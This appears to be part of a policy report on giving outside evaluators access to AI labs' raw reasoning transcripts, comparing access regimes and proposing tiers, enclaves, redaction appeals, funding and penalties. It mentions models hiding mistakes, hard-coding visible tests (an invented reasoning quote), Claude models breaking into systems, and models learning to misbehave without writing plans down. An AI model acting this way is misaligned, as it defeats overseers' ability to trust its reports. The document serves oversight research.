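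### Auditing the count of hidden tokens

Customers pay for hidden reasoning by the token, so some researchers have looked for ways to check the bill. In one example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), a model used 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens. The paper proposes estimating how long the reasoning should have been and comparing the estimate with the number of tokens billed.

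*CoIn* (2025) proposes a more direct check. The provider turns each hidden token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts the embeddings into a hash tree. The customer asks to see a few of them to check the claimed token count. A dishonest provider could still pad the reasoning with filler, so a small neural network estimates whether the sampled tokens are relevant to each other and to the answer. This relevance check is less certain than a hash because the network can be wrong.

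These audits are designed to catch overcharging, but an evaluator worries more about missing text. If it receives 1,800 tokens of raw reasoning for a run that the lab billed as 2,624, it can ask about the other 824. A lab that wanted to hide a passage could lower the reported count to match, though it would lose some revenue. The comparison is most useful for finding accidental gaps, like the missing half of Facebook's US users, or when the people preparing transcripts can't change the billing records.

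### What each tool protects

The tools help with different failures, and even together they do little for an evaluator's independence.

| Tool | Leakage | Completeness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's program | keeps most text unread if the lab limits the outputs | covers only the files supplied | lets the evaluator ask its own questions if the lab accepts the program |
| Attested enclave | protects each side's secrets from the other | covers only the files supplied | stops the lab from seeing the tests or altering the result |
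| Tamper-evident log | reveals only hashes | exposes deletions and edits made after logging | no direct help |
| Proof of inference | hides the weights | exposes some forged text, but not missing runs | no direct help |
| Token-count audit | reveals lengths and a few samples | may expose missing passages | no direct help |

An enclave comes closest to making the evaluator independent, because the lab can't secretly change an unwelcome result. But the lab still decides whether to load its transcripts, and its contract with the evaluator determines what the evaluator may publish. The lab could accept a classifier for cheating, refuse one for sabotage, and remove the count of deceptive transcripts from the report.

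## What the cases share, where they differ, and an access scheme built on them

Outsiders have read confidential records under very different terms. Six arrangements are similar enough to compare directly: the census research centers, Facebook's 2020 election studies, the Digital Services Act, and three METR projects, one with four companies, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

| | Census centers | Facebook 2020 studies | Digital Services Act | METR and four companies | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
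|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where reading happens | locked rooms, with some remote access | Meta's systems, with Meta's staff running the analysis | files or an enclave, as the regulator decides | METR's own computers, over an API | OpenAI's premises | Anthropic's offices and equipment |
| Who admits evaluators | Census Bureau | Meta, on academics' advice | national regulator | each company | OpenAI | Anthropic |
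| Who selects the records | researcher asks, Bureau approves | academics ask, Meta may refuse | researcher asks, regulator decides | METR runs its own tests, companies answer questions | OpenAI, partly at METR's request | METR, though Anthropic may decline requests |
| What may leave | reviewed statistics | results, but no raw data | set for each request | transcripts of METR's tests | a report with thirty raw passages | conclusions, and the evidence Anthropic clears |
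| Who controls redaction | Bureau, for confidentiality and scope | academics have the final say on wording | no company veto, but possibly a nondisclosure agreement | each company, for its own information | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who pays | researchers and host institutions | Meta, though the academics took no money | researchers' funders | METR's donors, with free model use | METR's donors, with free model use | METR's donors, with free model use |
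| Sanction | fine or prison for readers who disclose | none for refusing requests | fines for companies | no public penalty | no public penalty | no public penalty |

The Digital Services Act column is based only on the written rules, because no regulator had approved a request by mid-September 2026. None of the six arrangements has strong penalties for both a reader who leaks and an institution that obstructs. Where a company controls redaction, the evaluator cannot appeal to a neutral party who has seen the evidence.

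### Leaks by other routes

None of the known leaks in these cases came from a reader whom the holder of the records had vetted, though labs usually defend secrecy by citing the risk that outside readers will leak. The Census Bureau itself passed on names and addresses. Aleksandr Kogan collected Facebook data as an ordinary app developer, a thief took METR's key from a badly protected server, and outsiders extracted hidden reasoning through the labs' own customer interfaces.

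This is a better argument for strict control of copies and passwords than for admitting very few people. METR similarly says its confidentiality policy mainly addresses leaks in conversation and through computer systems, though it also reduces the risk from insiders.

The record at AI labs is still too short to be very reassuring. Three people read transcripts at OpenAI, and six work inside Anthropic. If one such reader in five leaked something, there would still be a 13% chance (0.8^9) that none of these nine had. Some leaks would also be almost impossible to detect. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another, which no access log would record.

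### Entry and publication

Labs have restricted what invited evaluators can publish more than what they can access. METR got more access at Anthropic than it expected, but could not publish most of its best evidence. Limits on quoting reasoning also predate the Hugging Face investigation. Sato, who worked on METR's GPT-5 evaluation, wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the redacted material included "some longer reasoning trace extracts", but that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions.

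For everyone else, getting access is the tighter limit. Its effect is harder to measure, because evaluators without access have no findings to publish or for a lab to redact. Established evaluators can be refused too. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

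The Census Bureau controls access more tightly than publication, which is roughly the opposite of what the labs do. Researchers wait months for access, but may then publish any conclusion once their figures pass a confidentiality check. This threatens independence less, because an official deciding on an application does not yet know what the researcher will find, while a lab that redacts a report after reading it knows which findings would hurt it. But whoever controls access can still keep out known critics, so labs should not control that either.

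### Eight steps and their precedents

A scheme for raw reasoning could therefore strictly limit copying, have someone other than the lab decide who gets access, and let the lab object to the release of particular secrets but not to auditors' conclusions. Most of these elements already exist somewhere, at least on paper, but nobody has combined them.

| Step | Nearest precedent | Untried part |
|---|---|---|
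| 1. Match access to the question | the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose | giving evaluators a right to each level |
| 2. Let an outside body admit evaluators | EU Digital Services Coordinators | quick admission to AI labs |
| 3. Let the evaluator choose the sample | random checks of the message board at OpenAI | random choice from a tamper-evident log of all transcripts |
| 4. Keep the reading in an enclave | census centers, on-site work at OpenAI | an enclave for raw reasoning that the lab does not run |
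| 5. Make the lab justify each redaction by a deadline, with an appeal | the Digital Services Act's amendment procedure | an appeal over passages in an evaluator's report |
| 6. Give a regulator an unredacted copy | the FTC's 2019 order for Facebook | a copy that includes raw reasoning |
| 7. Pay evaluators from a common fund | the foundations behind Social Science One | compulsory payments by AI labs |
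| 8. Penalize both leaks and obstruction | census law for leaks, EU law for obstruction | strong penalties for both in one scheme |

Suppose an evaluator at a university wants to know whether a lab's coding model conceals its mistakes from users. She would take these steps, roughly in order.

### Tiers of access

She should get the least sensitive material that can answer her question.

| Tier | Typical question | What the evaluator gets |
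|---|---|---|
| 1 | How often does a behavior occur? | totals from her own program, which the lab runs on its transcripts |
| 2 | Does the model cheat, or notice that someone is testing it? | raw reasoning from her own tests |
| 3 | How does the model behave in real use? | a random sample of the lab's transcripts |
| 4 | Why does it behave this way? | training records, activations and the ability to rerun the model |

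The auditor could begin at tier 1 with a program that counts transcripts in which the model notices an error but doesn't mention it in its answer. If the count is high, she needs tier 3 to read examples and discard false alarms. She needs tier 4 only if she wants to know whether training caused the behavior.

Charnock and colleagues would instead choose the level of access according to the model. They suggest that their lowest level might suit a minor update, and that their highest might suit a model with a large jump in abilities. This makes sense for tests of dangerous abilities, because a minor update is unlikely to change those abilities much. It suits raw reasoning less well, because a lab can accidentally train on the reasoning while preparing even a minor update.

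Tier 4 is necessary because a model's reasoning can mislead people about its motives. Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and in July 2026 Anthropic based its explanation on what Claude had written in its chain of thought. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic revised that explanation in September after resampling the transcripts and analyzing the model's activations. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

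METR wants similarly broad evidence after serious incidents, which The Decoder lists as the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and permission to run classifiers over the training data. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so tier 4 would be practical for only a few questions a year.

Letting more people read the reasoning could also make it less reliable as evidence. A lab that expects outsiders to read its models' reasoning has a reason to train the models to write presentable reasoning, and the models may then learn to misbehave without writing about it. At tier 4, an evaluator could check which graders had access to the reasoning during training. The regulator should punish a lab for withholding a transcript, but never merely because a transcript contains a plan to cheat. Otherwise, the easiest way for the lab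 to avoid a fine might be to train the model to stop writing such plans down.

This objection is partly right. Journalists and customers may punish a lab for an ugly quotation whatever the regulator does. A model can also inherit less informative reasoning from an earlier one, and the link may be hard to trace even with full training records.

### Admission by an outside body

The body that admits evaluators could be a regulator or a panel set up by law. To avoid the EU's delays, it should approve organizations and projects separately. It would first accredit the evaluator's organization by checking its expertise, finances and security, which might take months but would happen only every few years. For each project, the evaluator would send a short notice with her question and the tier she needs, and the body would have ten working days to answer. If it missed the deadline, she could start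 at tier 1, where very little can leak.

The labs could still capture such a body, and current arrangements already face a similar charge. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. For example, an accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest.

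If an outside body controlled access, the lab could no longer revoke it. The body could also require evaluators to declare close relationships and past jobs, and exclude them from projects where these matter. But few experts in this small field have no friends at the labs, and the body would have to hire its own staff from the same field. Those staff might gradually adopt the labs' idea of a reasonable request. Publishing the body's decisions and reasons would help outsiders notice this, but would not prevent it. The risk of capture would remain, though it would probably be smaller than when the lab chooses the evaluators.

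The shortage of evaluators looks more manageable. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about 140 working days of staff time. If five labs each hosted ten projects of that size a year, the work would take 7,000 days, or about 32 people working 220 days each. Some of these people already work at organizations other than METR. Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio, and is in early discussions with several others.

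A shortage of settled methods is harder to fix. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is still at an early stage. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could easily verify, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned to game it. Cotra, who was one of the investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, concludes that evidence about risk should be public. Two qualified evaluators could easily disagree about the same transcripts, and other researchers can help settle the dispute only if they can see some of the text. This objection applies to any scheme that ends in a confidential report, and it is a strong reason to protect the right to quote.

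### Sampling and reading

Before the university evaluator chooses any transcripts, the lab publishes the root of its tamper-evident log and the number of transcripts for each type of work. She then selects transcripts using random numbers from a public source, such as the next lottery draw, so neither side can influence the selection.

Sorting the transcripts by type matters when the important work is rare. If security tasks make up 0.5% of the log, a random sample of 300 transcripts has a 22% chance of containing none. The auditor should draw a separate sample from each type and add any transcripts that her program flagged.

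The auditor reads the transcripts in an enclave, at a terminal without storage. She can return until her report is final, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do. Ideally, a third party would run the enclave and log her searches, so that the lab does not learn her search terms. She would also need an AI model to help her read, preferably not the one under examination, because the transcripts can be very long. Wijk and colleagues report that most of the ones they received were, often running to many millions of tokens each.

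The labs' objection about security costs has some merit. During the attack in May 2026, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It also plans to hire a full-time security engineer, which a small university team could hardly afford. Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards take up staff time at the labs, which may lack people with the right experience.

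An enclave would move much of this burden from individual evaluators to a shared facility. The university evaluator would have no archive to protect, and she would hold a powerful API key only for her own tests at tier 2. Charnock and colleagues also recommend a dedicated liaison at each company and common standards to reduce the negotiation each project needs. The objection remains strong at tier 4, because running a frontier model in a sealed environment is expensive and the technology is immature.

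### The risk in thirty quoted passages

The evaluator finds several passages where the model decides to hide a mistake, and she wants to quote them. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigators to thirty raw passages, so thirty is a useful number for estimating how much a rival could gain from quotations.

We assume each passage has 200 tokens, or about 150 words, which is longer than most passages in the investigators' report. We also assume each exchange in a distillation campaign produces 1,000 tokens of output.

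| Material | Items | Total tokens | Compared with thirty passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty quoted passages | 30 | 6,000 | 1 |
| One hundred quoted passages | 100 | 20,000 | about 3 times |
| DeepSeek's campaign, reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 150 million | 25,000 times |
| Zhipu's processing of captured reasoning | 770,609 | 771 million | 128,000 times |
| Alibaba's campaign, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 151 billion | 25 million times |

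A rival would need 25,000 reports with thirty passages each to match even DeepSeek's campaign. If the exchanges averaged only 100 tokens, it would still need 2,500 reports. The quotations therefore pose a negligible risk as training data, and allowing a hundred per report would hardly change that.

The archive behind a report is much more valuable. If the 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI averaged 2 million tokens, they contained 2.6 billion tokens in total, about 17 times as many as DeepSeek's campaign. Much of that text would be commands and program output instead of reasoning, but a thief could still learn a great deal from it. Unlike a limit on quotations, an enclave protects against this risk.

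Quotations can still reveal a lab's methods, and a single word may be enough. One agent in the attack on Hugging Face chose a name to distinguish itself from another agent with the same task. Wijk and colleagues write the name as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed the second part as intellectual property. The agent had introduced itself as having a much larger remaining budget, so the removed part probably gave the size of that budget.

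Replacing a few characters protected this number. A limit of thirty passages would not have protected it if the name had appeared in one of them.

### Redaction with reasons and an appeal

The evaluator sends her draft to the lab, which has ten working days to mark the passages it wants to change. For each passage, the lab must state in writing which of four things it would reveal: a training method, an unreleased product, private data or dangerous technical detail. It must also propose the smallest change that would protect that information. The evaluator may publish anything the lab has not marked by the deadline, but she must remove any private data or dangerous technical detail she finds herself.

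In an invented example, the evaluator quotes the model's reasoning as "The grader runs only the 14 visible tests, so I'll hard-code those and not mention it." The lab objects that this reveals how it trains the model, and proposes deleting the passage. She offers to replace "14" with "[some]". If they cannot agree, a third party with clearance reads the passage and the lab's reasons, and decides within another ten working days. The third party could be a retired judge with a technical adviser, provided neither has recently worked for a lab or an evaluator.

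The third party would probably accept the evaluator's version, since readers need to see the plan but not the number of tests. The third party should also keep a running record of what earlier reports have revealed, because someone could combine two harmless details to work out a secret, as can happen with census tables.

The lab may also point out factual errors, but the evaluator decides what to change and publishes a list of the substantial changes. Readers could then tell a correction from a softened conclusion.

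An appeal would not always make the evidence public, because some of it may be a genuine secret. The evaluator would then have to describe the gap as METR did, with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Unlike in METR's case, someone other than the lab would have confirmed that the gap was necessary.

If project approval takes ten working days and she reads for 20, the two stages of review bring the total to 50 working days, or ten weeks. That excludes the time to write the report, but it is far shorter than the 33 weeks an application under the Digital Services Act can take. She would have a reasonable chance of publishing before the lab replaced the model.

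### A copy for the regulator

The regulator receives the full report, including everything the lab removed from the public version. Anthropic's dispute with the UK Parliament shows why the law should require this. On December 4, Anthropic refused to show a House of Commons committee the redacted evidence. The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a copy in confidence by December 11. Byrne recognized the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of public view, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee that has to scrutinize AI.

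Byrne's distinction is sound, and the FTC's order for Facebook already applies it. Under the scheme, the regulator would not have to negotiate for a copy after the lab had seen the conclusions.

A government copy is also risky, however, because officials might want a lab's training methods for military purposes or to help a favored company. The law should let the regulator use the copy only for safety oversight and bar other agencies from demanding it, as US law does for census returns. The regulator could also read the supporting transcripts in the enclave, so it would not need its own archive. But a legislature can repeal these protections in an emergency, as Congress did for census data in wartime, so some risk would remain.

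### Funding and penalties

AI companies supply METR with model access and tokens, and the investigators at OpenAI used roughly $67,000 worth of free tokens a day. Few evaluators could afford that, so a lab can make serious work impossible by withdrawing the free tokens.

A common fund would weaken this hold. Each large lab would pay in a fixed share of its revenue, and the labs would have no say in which evaluators the fund paid. A levy of 0.1% on a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $20 million a year. The law could also require labs to give each approved project a set amount of free model use. Evaluators might become reluctant to offend whoever ran the fund, so the fund should make multi-year grants and leave room for charitable donors to support evaluators too.

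A reader who deliberately leaked a secret would lose accreditation and could face criminal penalties like those that apply to census researchers. The scheme should treat an organization that quickly reported an honest mistake much more leniently, or organizations would have a reason to hide incidents like METR's misfiled data. Reporting an alarming finding to the regulator should never count as a leak.

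A lab that withheld, altered or delayed records would pay a fine based on its revenue, as under the EU's laws, because a fixed maximum like Illinois's is too small to deter a large lab. The fine should also apply to careless omissions, at a lower rate if the lab found and corrected them itself.

### The effect on voluntary access

Labs might respond by ending evaluators' current voluntary arrangements. Wijk and colleagues worried about discouraging labs from inviting evaluators even without legal penalties. The risk is credible because a lab that hosts evaluators voluntarily may see little reason to offer more than the law requires.

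Voluntary access is already unreliable, though, as the British institute found in September. For transcripts, a legal right would more than replace what evaluators might lose, because a lab that refused to hand them over would face a penalty. A law that covered only released models would leave a serious gap, so the scheme should also cover models that a lab uses internally or tests at large scale.

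Candor is harder for the law to replace. An engineer who now speaks freely to an embedded evaluator might be much more careful if the evaluator's notes could lead to a fine. The regulator could promise not to use interview notes as evidence against a lab except in cases of deliberate deception, but some engineers would still say less. This part of the objection holds, and it is a reason to introduce the scheme gradually. Lawmakers could start by requiring only tiers 1 and 2, where evaluators rely least on help from the lab's staff, and see whether voluntary access shrinks before requiring the deeper tiers.
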